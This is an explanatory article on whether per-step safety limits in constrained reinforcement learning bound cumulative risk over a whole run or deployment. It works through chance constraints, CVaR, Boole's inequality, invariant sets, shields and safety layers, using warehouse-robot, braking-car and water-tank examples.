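# Do per-step safety limits bound cumulative risk in constrained reinforcement learning?

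## What does a per-step limit promise, and what does a cumulative bound promise?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. A per-step limit is a condition that each decision must meet, while a cumulative bound is a condition on everything that happens over a whole run, or across the many runs of a deployment. Per-step limits attract engineers because a controller can check them on the spot, but people who share a building with a machine the agent controls care about the cumulative bound.

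Whether a per-step limit guarantees a cumulative bound depends on how each is defined, and the literature uses several definitions of both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept. It lists seven notions of safety, ranging from keeping the average cost within a budget to never letting the state leave a safe set, with different algorithms suited to each.

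### States, actions, costs and the CMDP

Consider a warehouse robot that carries shelves among human workers. One shift is a run of T = 1,000 steps, and the robot makes one decision at each step. If it hits a person, it fails and the shift ends. The state sₜ at step t consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the people nearby. The action aₜ is the motor command the robot issues. The next state is partly random because people turn corners without warning. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it has observed. A deployment is many shifts, perhaps with many robots.

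Each step has a reward and a cost. The reward r(sₜ, aₜ) might count shelves delivered. The cost c(sₜ, aₜ) measures harm, often as 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Two such costs are useful for the robot. The collision cost is 1 on the step where the robot hits someone, and the proximity cost is 1 on every step where it moves within half a metre of a person. A collision ends the shift, so it can happen only once per shift, but close passes can happen up to 1,000 times.

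The standard model that puts these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β,

where the sums run over the steps, E is the average over all the runs a policy might produce, β is the limit, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight (γ = 1 counts all steps alike). The limit in the original CMDP is therefore already cumulative. Part of its popularity is computational. As Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out, an expected cost is a linear function of how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, so that a linear program can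 solve the whole problem when the transition probabilities are known.

### Four limits on a single step

The plainest per-step limit is a ceiling on the cost of every action:

(a) c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every step of every run.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) build their survey, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, around this condition. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imposes a similar one, h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at all times, where h is zero or negative exactly in the safe region. If the robot's cost is the collision cost and w is 0, limit (a) forbids collisions outright and leaves no further risk to bound, but it is hard to meet when people may step in front of the robot. For a graded cost, such as the robot's speed when someone is near, a positive limit makes more sense, but it allows a thousand actions in a row to each reach that limit.

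Once some chance of failure is unavoidable, the limit has to apply to a probability. Let Fₜ be the event that the robot hits someone at step t, and hₜ the history, that is, everything that has happened up to then. The hazard is the probability that the next step fails, given the history so far and no failure yet. A limit on it reads:

(b) P(Fₜ | hₜ, no failure before t) ≤ ε after every history hₜ.

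The word "every" does the work here. The limit must hold in an empty aisle, in a crowded one, and with a dirty camera. A much looser condition drops the history:

(c) P(Fₜ) ≤ ε for each time t.

This probability is an average over all the ways a shift might have gone by time t. Suppose a sensor fault strikes on one shift in 10,000, and that after the fault the robot has an even chance of hitting someone at each decision. If the robot is otherwise harmless, its failure probability at any fixed time is at most 0.0001, so it satisfies (c) with ε = 0.0001 even though its hazard after the fault is 0.5. Any robot that meets (b) also meets (c) with the same ε, because an average of numbers below ε is below ε, but a robot can meet (c) without meeting (b), as this one does.

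The literature is not always clear about whether it means (b) or (c). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeats a division of instantaneous constraints into explicit ones, which a formula can check, and implicit ones, such as the probability of crashing into an unsafe area at each step. That description fits (b) and (c) equally well. A modelling convention can also blur the difference between a per-step limit and a cumulative bound. If the model keeps a failed robot in a "failed" state until the end of the shift, then "failed at time T" means "failed at some time up to T", and condition (c) at the last step already bounds the risk over the whole run. Here Fₜ always means a failure that occurs at step t itself.

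The last kind of limit looks past the next step:

(d) P(failure at some later point | hₜ, aₜ, continuation π′) ≤ ε.

The probability is now that of eventual failure after the action, so estimating it requires an assumption π′ about how the agent behaves afterwards. Zhao and colleagues describe several methods of this type. In Conservative Safety Critics, a learned function called the safety critic estimates how likely a proposed action is to lead to a violation, and is deliberately biased towards overestimating. The agent draws new actions from its policy until one scores below the threshold. In Recovery RL, a critic estimates the likelihood of a violation in the near future, and a separate recovery policy takes over when the estimate is too high. For the warehouse robot, π′ might be "carry on as usual" or "brake and wait for the aisle to clear". The same action can fail under the first assumption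 and pass under the second, and (d) does not require the robot to behave at the next step as π′ assumes.

### Four bounds on a whole run

The CMDP bounds the average total cost C of a run: E[C] ≤ β. With the proximity cost and β = 10, the robot may average up to ten close passes per shift over many shifts, but the bound does not limit the number in any particular shift. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this explicitly. It also explains that "with high probability" in its safety theorem refers to the randomness of learning: with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner selects for execution has an expected cost within the limit. This probability is not the share of shifts that stay within the limit.

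Run-level risk is that share, or rather its complement: the probability that at least one failure occurs in a run. A limit on it,

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_T) ≤ Δ,

goes by the name of joint chance constraint, in contrast to the separate or individual chance constraints that (c) places on each time. With the collision cost and Δ = 0.01, no more than one shift in a hundred, in the long run, contains a collision. Lu and Yi study a more general form in which the run counts as a failure when its total discounted cost exceeds a budget d, so that the limit becomes P(C > d) ≤ δ. Without discounting, and with a collision cost of 0 or 1 and d = 0, the two forms coincide. The price is computational: the constraint depends on whole trajectories, and the set of policies that satisfy it is in general not convex, so the linear program is no longer available.

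Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.01, the bound CVaR_α(C) ≤ β means that the worst 1% of shifts have a mean cost of at most β. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents CVaR as a replacement for the expected cost in a CMDP where extreme outcomes matter.

The strictest bound on a given total C is a hard budget, which requires C ≤ ξ with probability one. If ξ is 30 close passes, no shift has more than 30.

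Two robots show how much these bounds can differ. Robot A makes exactly ten close passes in every shift. Robot B makes none in 99 shifts out of 100, and in the remaining shift spends all 1,000 decisions too close to people. Both average ten close passes per shift, so both meet or both fail any expected-cost limit. The CVaR at one per cent is 10 for A and 1,000 for B. A always stays within a hard budget of 30, while B breaks it on one shift in a hundred. But if a single close pass counts as a failure, A is worse, with a run-level risk of 100 per cent against 1 per cent for B. Tightening one of the four bounds may therefore leave the risk measured by another unchanged, or even increase it.

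### How the formulations relate

Zhao and colleagues distinguish constraints on a sum or a probability, which most early work in the CMDP framework enforced, from constraints that are "instantaneous and deterministic". In their example, a robot holding a glass may release it only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Whether release is acceptable depends only on the present state, and a mistake is irreversible. In their state-wise CMDP, a policy is admissible only if every transition it can produce stays below the ceiling in (a). An ordinary CMDP would allow an occasional broken glass as long as the average stayed within budget.

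Zhao and colleagues then separate methods that respect the ceiling only once training has converged from methods that also respect it during training. The second kind needs prior knowledge, such as the equations of motion, an accurate simulator or a set of recorded transitions, and the guarantee weakens as that knowledge does. In practice, their state-wise category is wider than its definition, because it includes the safety critics described under (d), whose threshold applies to an estimated probability of future violation. Zhao and colleagues note that an imperfect critic weakens the guarantee. A method labelled "state-wise" may therefore enforce (a) or only approximate it through (d).

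In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove which constraint formulations can replace which others. Of the seven they compare, three are cumulative bounds already defined: expected total cost, the joint chance constraint and the hard budget. A fourth limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The other three are per-step: limit (a) with a fixed ceiling, limit (a) with a ceiling that varies over time, and a limit on the expected cost at each time. When the cost is 0 or 1, the last of these is limit (c) with a separate ε for every step. The survey does not list limits (b) and (d) separately, but either takes the form of (a) if the designer defines the cost as the probability it constrains.

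Their central lemma converts a total into a series of checks. Start with a budget η₀ = ξ and after each step update what remains:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ.

Because costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within ξ exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. For the robot with 30 permitted close passes and no discounting, the check has no effect until the thirtieth pass. After that, it allows only zero-cost actions, which may not exist. A hard budget is therefore a special case of limit (a) with a varying ceiling. Wachi and colleagues apply the same argument to averages instead of totals and conclude that the ordinary CMDP limit is a special case of a per-step limit on expected cost. They consider the per-step formulations more general and easier to handle in both theory and practice.

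Per-step limits suffice here only because the ceiling is the remaining budget, which depends on what the agent has already done and, in the version with averages, on the policy itself. Fixed ceilings cannot replace it. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and a total budget of 1. One policy incurs its cost at the first step, another at the second, and both respect the budget. Any pair of fixed ceilings that admits both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so it also admits a policy that incurs a cost at both steps and exceeds the budget. The equivalence therefore holds for an agent that tracks past costs, but not for a controller that compares every action with the same constant. Lu and Yi's agent does track them, because its policies choose actions based on the state, the time and a rounded remaining budget.

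The joint chance constraint enters through Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. That sum is also the expected number of failures:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(F_T) = E[number of failures].

So a limit of Δ on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits run-level risk to Δ. Wachi and colleagues call the first limit a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that meets it also meets the limit on run-level risk. Optimisation researchers have long used the same reasoning. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives it as the standard way to replace a joint chance constraint with individual ones, whose allowances must sum to no more than the joint allowance, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback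 Gain Selection* (2026) uses it in a controller.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step, but the reverse does not hold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the implication for a robot that must stay in a safe set for a whole episode, and stress that the two constraints are not equivalent. For example, a robot that spends 100 decisions too close to people in one shift out of 200 has a run-level risk of 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01, but its expected count is 0.5 unsafe steps per shift, which is far over that limit. For collisions, the two measures are equal, because the first collision ends the shift and the count can only be 0 or 1.

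Discounting can undermine even the inference from per-step limits to a cumulative bound. Mestres and colleagues give each step an equal share of the permitted risk, one in 100,000 for a target of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, and apply the discount to both costs and allowances. Their formula then guarantees a run-level risk of at most about 1.7 per cent when the discount factor γ is 0.999. At γ = 0.99 the bound is roughly 2,300 times the target, which is above 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. This happens because a failure at the last of the 1,000 steps has a weight of only about 0.00004 and barely counts towards the discounted limit. A tighter allowance restores the guarantee but makes the policy more conservative. They still prefer some discounting because it worked better in their experiments.

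Robots A and B also show that the same per-step limit can allow very different run-level risks. If A's ten close passes fall at random over the shift, each robot has a 1 per cent chance of a close pass at any given decision. Both then meet limit (c) with the same ε, but the run-level risk is 100 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B. For a run of T steps, which of the limits (a) to (d) implies which of the four cumulative bounds, and with what numbers? What conditions does each implication require on the costs, the dependence between steps, and the agent's later behaviour?

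## How fast does a fixed per-step risk add up?

Suppose the warehouse robot meets limit (b), so that its hazard never exceeds ε. Let Sₜ be the probability that a shift has had no collision after t steps, with S₀ = 1. To get through t steps, a shift must get through the first t − 1 and then through one more. By the chain rule of probability,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ × (1 − h̄ₜ),

where h̄ₜ is the average hazard at step t among the shifts that have had no collision so far. None of the hazards in that average exceeds ε, so the average does not either, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the surviving shifts survive the next step. Repeating the argument T times gives

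P(at least one failure in T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The argument does not assume that the steps are independent, although the formula has the same form as the one for T independent coin tosses. If a near miss at step 10 leaves the robot badly placed at step 11, limit (b) still requires a hazard of at most ε at step 11, because the near miss is part of the history. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the reverse inequality, also without assuming independence, for language-model agents that carry out a task but overlook a safety instruction from many turns earlier. If the hazard is at least ε at each of n opportunities, the risk is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. When the hazard is exactly ε at every step, the risk equals the upper bound, so nobody can tighten that bound without knowing more about the system.

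The equation for Sₜ is exact. *On the Probability of First Success in Differential Evolution* (2026) uses it for a search algorithm, where the event of interest is the first good solution instead of the first failure. Only the average h̄ₜ enters the equation, so limit (b) is stricter than the bound requires. The robot with the rare sensor fault breaks limit (b), yet its run-level risk is at most 0.01%. But there are practical reasons to impose ε on every history. A controller observes one history, not the average over all possible shifts, and only a limit on every history protects a person standing in front of the robot after the fault.

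### Sums instead of products

Limit (c) does not condition on the history, so the product argument no longer works. Boole's inequality still applies, so if the probability of a violation is at most ε at each step, the probability of at least one violation in T steps is at most Tε. Expected costs add even when the steps depend on one another, so if the expected cost of each step is at most w, the expected cost of the run is at most Tw.

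The limits therefore imply the following bounds over a run of T steps. In the rows for (b) and (c), the total is the number of failures, and in the row for (b), the run ends at the first failure.

| Per-step limit | Expected total | Run-level risk | CVaR over the worst fraction α | Hard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) cost ≤ w | Tw | none, if w permits a failure | Tw | Tw |
| (b) hazard ≤ ε | 1 − (1 − ε)^T | 1 − (1 − ε)^T | [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / α | none |
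| (c) P(Fₜ) ≤ ε | Tε | Tε | Tε / α | none |

The CVaR bounds for (b) and (c) hold because the worst fraction α of runs cannot contribute more than the whole expected cost. These bounds are weak but sometimes exact, as with Robot B's close passes, where the CVaR at one per cent is a hundred times the average. Limit (d) also covers a collision that the action causes immediately, so it implies (b) with the same ε and gives bounds that are at least as tight.

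### One shift and a hundred shifts

With ε = 0.0001, the product formula limits the risk over a shift of 1,000 steps to 9.5%, and Boole's inequality limits it to 10%. Over a hundred shifts, or 100,000 steps, the product formula's bound rises to 99.995%, while Boole's inequality gives 10, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. For small ε, (1 − ε)^T is close to e^(−Tε), so the product formula's bound depends mainly on Tε. This bound is roughly Tε when Tε is well below 1, and it reaches 63% at Tε = 1, which takes this robot ten shifts.

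To keep the risk of a 1,000-step shift at 1%, ε has to be about 0.00001. Longer runs and stricter targets soon require an ε too small for engineers to test easily. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a passenger in a small autonomous aircraft who wants to reach a destination within 30 minutes and accepts a risk of at most 0.001% of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. If the aircraft makes one decision per second and the risk is divided equally, each decision is allowed a risk of about six in a billion. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for monitoring risks from AI systems, divides a permitted failure probability δ equally over three components and T steps, so each component gets δ/(3T) per step, minus a margin for calibration error.

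*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) addresses planning with incomplete information about the state. It criticizes the joint chance constraint because the probability of staying safe throughout a run falls as the horizon grows, which makes a fixed threshold harder to meet. It proposes applying the threshold separately to each factor of that probability. This removes the difficulty, but it also removes the guarantee for the whole run. For example, if each of a hundred factors is 0.99, their product is only 0.37.

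The same arithmetic applies to a deployment, with shifts in place of steps. If each shift has a 1% risk of a collision, regardless of what happened in earlier shifts, the chance of at least one collision in a hundred shifts is 63%. A company running 20 such robots, each for one shift a day, completes a hundred shifts in five days. To keep the risk of any collision to 1% over 5,000 shifts, about a year's work for the fleet, it needs a risk of no more than about two in a million per shift, or two in a billion per step.

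The phrase "whatever happened in the shifts before it" is essential. Shen and colleagues also write the risk over a series of tasks as a product, in which each factor is the probability of getting through a task given that all earlier tasks were safe. Suppose instead that one robot in a hundred leaves the factory with a misaligned camera and hits someone on its first shift, while the others are harmless. A buyer who picks one robot at random faces a 1% risk on the first shift and still only 1% over a hundred shifts, because a robot that hits no one on its first shift is harmless. A buyer of a hundred robots with independent defects faces a 63% risk that at least one of them hits someone on the first shift.

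### When failures cluster

Dependence matters even more under limit (c), because that limit fixes the failure probability at each time without fixing how failures group into runs. Take 1,000 steps with a probability of exactly 0.0001 of an unsafe step at each time. If all the unsafe steps fall in the same runs, one run in 10,000 is unsafe from beginning to end and the rest are clean, so the run-level risk is 0.01%. If no run ever contains two unsafe steps, the risk is 10%. Independent steps give 9.5%, close to the top of the range. The general relation is

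run-level risk = expected number of unsafe steps ÷ average number in runs that have any.

The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1 per run in every case. If unsafe steps come in groups of ten, with one group per bad run, the risk that a run contains any is 1%, and the 10% bound from Boole's inequality is ten times the actual risk.

If a collision ends the shift, each shift can have at most one, so Boole's inequality is exact. A collision probability of 0.0001 at each of the 1,000 times then gives a run-level risk of exactly 10%. The risk under limit (b) is slightly lower, at 9.5%, because fewer shifts remain at later steps, so a constant hazard produces fewer collisions there. To keep the probability at 0.0001 at every time, the hazard among the surviving shifts would have to rise to about 0.00011 by the end of the shift, which limit (b) forbids.

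A correct bound on cumulative risk can be useless when failures at different steps share a cause. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) bounds the risk for a driving agent with a safety filter that checks n steps ahead. The filter relies on an estimate of traffic conditions, which falls outside its stated error region with probability at most α, and on a forecast of the distance to other vehicles, which is too optimistic at any given step with probability at most q. By Boole's inequality, the risk over n steps is at most α + nq. For a longer run of T steps, Tomashevskiy adds up the bounds for blocks of n steps to get ⌈T/n⌉ × (α + nq), where the half-brackets mean rounding up, and concludes that the risk grows at most linearly with time.

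With α = 0.01, q = 0.00001 and blocks of n = 10 steps, values chosen here for illustration, each block has a risk of at most 1.01%. Over 1,000 steps, the bounds for the hundred blocks add up to 101%, which guarantees nothing. But traffic conditions in Tomashevskiy's model stay constant within an episode, and the agent estimates the error region once, at the start. A wrong estimate is therefore a single event, but the block formula includes its probability a hundred times. Including it once gives a bound of α + Tq, or 2%, for an episode of 1,000 steps. Whether the same per-step checks support a useful guarantee thus depends on how carefully the analyst treats dependence.

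### Counting the steps

T has to be the length of the run, which is often much longer than a controller's planning horizon. A model predictive controller plans N steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* bounds the joint risk over its planning horizon, but each new plan comes with a new allowance. If that allowance is 1% over 20 steps and the controller spreads it evenly, every executed step may carry a risk of 0.05%, so the cumulative bound over the horizon becomes a per-step limit over the run. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is then 39%.

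Steps where nothing can go wrong, however, add no risk. Shen and colleagues apply their formula to safety-critical opportunities, such as a chance to delete a file, rather than to conversation turns. If only 50 of the robot's 1,000 decisions take place near people and the hazard is zero at the others, the risk over a shift is at most 0.5% instead of 9.5%.

The limit also has to hold for the histories the agent encounters. Suppose engineers measure a hazard below ε while the robot follows a slow test policy, and then train a faster policy that brings it into crowded aisles at full speed. The measurements do not cover those histories, so neither formula applies to the new policy. Tomashevskiy's guarantee is also conditional, because it assumes that the filter has found an action sequence that passes its check. When none passes, the agent takes a conservative fallback action, and the theorem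 does not cover the consequences.

### A run without an end

Many systems have no planned last step. If the hazard is at least some constant ε > 0 after every history, the equation for Sₜ gives S_T ≤ (1 − ε)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so failure is certain sooner or later. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version in which the lower bounds ε₁, ε₂, … may differ from step to step. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x),

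S_T ≤ (1 − ε₁) × … × (1 − ε_T) ≤ e^−(ε₁ + … + ε_T),

and the right-hand side goes to zero whenever the sum is infinite. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses the same steps for a system that repeats a statistical check until one result crosses a fixed threshold. If each check has a 5% chance of crossing it by luck, whatever the earlier results, an accidental crossing is more likely than not after 14 checks.

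Noise often keeps the hazard above a positive minimum. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, warn that when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as under a normal distribution, staying in the safe set with high probability at each moment no longer ensures long-term safety. Suppose a robot must stay within one metre of the centre of an aisle, but at each step a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres moves it away from the point it aims for. Even if it always aims for the centre, which is its safest choice, it has a probability of about six in ten million of leaving the aisle at each step. It will eventually leave, on average after about 1.7 million steps, or 1,700 shifts of 1,000 steps each.

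A system has a positive chance of never failing only if its hazards shrink fast enough. Suppose the hazard at step t is at most εₜ, and the εₜ sum to a finite number σ. If σ is below 1, the chance of never failing is at least 1 − σ, because Boole's inequality also holds for infinitely many events. If σ is 1 or more, the chance is still positive as long as every εₜ is below 1. After enough steps the remaining εₜ sum to less than 1, and the system has a positive chance of surviving the finitely many steps before that point. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They sum to exactly 1, so Boole's inequality gives no information, but the product of the per-step survival probabilities converges to about 0.29.

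Even if the hazard falls towards zero, failure can still be certain eventually. This happens when the hazard at step t is 0.01/t, because the sum of the hazards grows without limit, but the probability of failure reaches one half only after more than 10²⁹ steps. For any real machine, the risk up to a stated horizon matters more than whether it would eventually fail.

A constant per-step limit ε guarantees a risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T over a run of T steps. In an endless run, it allows any total risk from zero to 100%, because ε is only an upper limit on the hazard. If the hazard stays at ε, failure is certain. But a robot that works for one shift and then parks for good also meets the limit, as does an agent that enters a region where nothing can go wrong and provably never leaves it.

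## Can every step pass its check while failure is already unavoidable?

In a deterministic example, a car is 20 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s each second. Stopping from speed v at constant deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 25 m at full braking, so the car will hit the wall whatever its controller does.

The controller applies the simplest form of limit (a), in which touching the wall has a cost of 1 and the permitted cost is 0. Once a second, it predicts where the car will be one second later and allows any action that leaves the car clear of the wall.

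| Time | Speed | Gap to the wall | Gap one second later, under full braking | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 20 m | 11 m | passes |
| 1 s | 8 m/s | 11 m | 4 m | passes |
| 2 s | 6 m/s | 4 m | none | fails for every action |

The check passes at the first two decisions, although the crash is already unavoidable. Even coasting would have passed at the first. At the third decision no action can pass, so the check fails, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

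A policy that met this limit at every step would never crash, but a controller that checks only one step at a time can reach a state where no action meets it. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, attribute this problem to unsafe states. If only actions can be unsafe, every state has a safe action, and an algorithm can treat each step separately. But when states can be unsafe too, an action that is harmless now may lead to a violation several steps later.

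Looking further ahead helps, but a fixed number of steps is not enough. Under full braking from 10 m/s, the car covers 9 m in one second, 16 m in two, 21 m in three, 24 m in four and 25 m in five. A three-second forecast therefore detects the problem at 20 m but misses it at 23 m. At 20 m/s the car needs ten seconds and 100 m to stop, so a five-second forecast, which is long enough at 10 m/s, is too short.

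### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if some policy can still avoid failure forever. The car's state is recoverable if its distance to the wall is at least v²/4, the stopping distance under full braking (coming to rest exactly at the wall does not count as a crash). At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, the car is in a safe state because it is not touching anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car needs 25 m to stop.

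A one-step check does suffice if it tests for the right thing. Take a set K of states with two properties:

1. Every state in K is safe.
2. From every state in K, at least one permitted action leads back into K with certainty.

Control theorists call such a set invariant. Suppose the run starts in K and the check allows an action only if every next state it can produce lies in K. The second property guarantees that at least one action passes. Every passing action leads to another state in K, which is safe by the first property. By induction, the run never fails, whatever its length T and whichever passing actions the agent chooses.

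The recoverable states of the car form such a set. In one second of full braking from speed v, the gap shrinks by v − 1 metres, and the stopping distance shrinks by the same amount, from v²/4 to (v − 2)²/4. A car that has enough room to stop therefore still has enough after braking for a second. (Below 2 m/s, it stops within the second.) A check based on this set allows the car to coast for a second at 10 m/s only if the gap is at least 35 m, because the car travels 10 m while coasting and then needs 25 m to stop.

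Smaller invariant sets also give a guarantee, but they restrict the agent more. For example, the set of all states in which the car stands still is invariant, but a car confined to it cannot move. The recoverable states are the largest invariant set. Every state in an invariant set is recoverable, by the induction above. The recoverable states are themselves an invariant set because a policy that avoids failure forever from a recoverable state can only move to recoverable states.

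When the number of states is finite, a computer can find this set by elimination. It starts with all safe states, deletes those from which every action might leave the set, and repeats until there are no more to delete. For a car at 10 m/s, the first round deletes gaps below 9 m, the second deletes gaps below 16 m, and the third deletes gaps below 21 m, including the 20 m gap from which the car can't avoid failure. After five rounds, the threshold reaches 25 m and stops changing.

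### Shields that allow no risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turned this elimination into a component for learning agents, called a shield. They build it from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse finite model of the environment. They use these to set up a game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the system responds with an action. A state is recoverable if the system can stay safe from there whatever the environment does. The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice afterward and replace any action that could lead out of the recoverable states.

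One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. A controller that predicted only the next second would open it at 97 litres, since the level could rise no higher than 99 in that time. After two seconds the level could reach 101 litres and the tank would overflow, with the valve still locked open.

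Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that an allowed action always exists and no sequence of allowed actions breaks the specification. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action creates some probability of a later violation whatever the agent does afterwards. Both results assume that the environment behaves as modelled. If a burst pipe delivers 5 litres per second, the tank can overflow without any fault in the shield, and Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from what the shield must prevent. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because an agent whose unsafe actions were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

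*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of probability. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s that any policy can achieve. The paper's local rule allows an action in s if the expected value of V at the next state equals V(s), meaning that the action does not raise the lowest achievable probability of failure. When V is zero at the start, allowed actions lead only to states where V is also zero. If the designer tolerates no risk, the rule is safe, because it turns every policy into one that never fails, and maximally permissive, because it leaves every policy that already never fails unchanged.

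The second half of that claim has a short proof. Suppose a policy has a positive probability of reaching some state and then taking an action that the rule blocks. That action has a positive probability of leading to a state from which even the best policy sometimes fails. Multiplying these probabilities by the probability of failure from that state gives a positive number, so the policy was not free of risk. Good behaviour elsewhere cannot remove this risk, so the shield can block the action without using information about what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

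Per-step limits can therefore bound cumulative risk when the allowed risk is zero. A check that keeps the system in the set of states from which failure is still avoidable prevents failure without forbidding any safe action. But this set is hard to find, especially for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

### Correcting the action at each step

Robots and cooling plants have infinitely many possible states and actions, so the elimination procedure does not apply directly. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a much cheaper device, the safety layer. A small neural network, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions, predicts how a safety signal such as a temperature or a distance will change over one step. The prediction is linear in the action:

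c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

If the agent's proposed action μ would push the signal above its limit C, the layer makes the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit. With one active constraint the solution is a formula:

a = μ − λ g(s), where λ = max{0, (g(s)·μ + c(s) − C) / (g(s)·g(s))}.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, which were steering a ball in one dimension and in three, and flying a spaceship through a corridor and around an arena. With the safety layer, the agent committed no violations in any of ten training runs on any task. The usual alternative is to penalise the agent for going near the boundary, but a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every setting they tried.

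The layer nevertheless checks only the next step, and predicting that step perfectly would not save the car. The gap after one second of braking at rate b is exactly d − v + b/2, which is linear in b, so the layer's model would predict it without error. At the third decision, its formula would give a braking rate of 4 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. The formula does not limit the size of the corrected action, even though the spaceship's thrust has a fixed range. Zhao and colleagues' survey table lists the safety layer as guaranteeing safety during training if cost functions are linear. Linearity is not sufficient by itself, because the proof also assumes that an action satisfying the constraint exists, and for the car that assumption fails.

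Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable in general, because some actions have long-term effects. They rely on physical systems in which one or a few steps are enough to correct course, and they add a margin. The layer starts to act 0.1 from the edge of the ball's unit-sized region, and 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. A fixed margin of m metres protects the car up to a speed of 2√m metres per second. A 9 m margin is enough at 6 m/s but not at 10 m/s, which requires 25 m. A car at 1 m/s can stop in 25 cm, so a 25 m margin is mostly wasted at that speed. The zero violations therefore depend as much on the speeds in these tasks as on the layer.

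### Learning which states are recoverable

Later work tries to learn the set itself, mostly under the name of feasible set. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates temporary safety, which concerns the present state, from persistent safety, which concerns the whole path ahead. It starts from a function h(s) that is zero or negative in safe states, and gives each state the value of the most dangerous point on the path that follows. Under the best possible policy and without randomness, this value obeys

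V_h(s) = max{h(s), min over actions of V_h(s′)}.

A state is recoverable exactly when V_h(s) ≤ 0. With h equal to minus the gap, the car that cannot stop in time has an h of −20, which is within the limit, but a V_h of +5, because even under full braking it would need 5 m more than the gap to stop. The equation links each state only to the next one, so an agent can learn V_h from single transitions, much as it learns expected reward. Checking V_h one step ahead then accounts for all later steps as well.

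A policy's feasible set can be much smaller than the set of recoverable states. A cautious driver who never brakes harder than 1 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a 30 m gap is infeasible for that policy even though harder braking would stop the car in time. A method that learned feasibility only for its current policy would avoid many states it could handle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of this approach, names finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge.

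An alternative to V_h is the expected discounted number of future violations, which is also zero exactly when no violations lie ahead. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers V_h better suited to continuous limits, such as the distance to an obstacle, because violation counts usually rest on a yes-or-no signal. The distance provides information on every approach, including those that end safely, while a yes-or-no signal stays at zero until the first crash. This makes the yes-or-no signal hard to learn from when the data contain few crashes, as in the setting of *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026).

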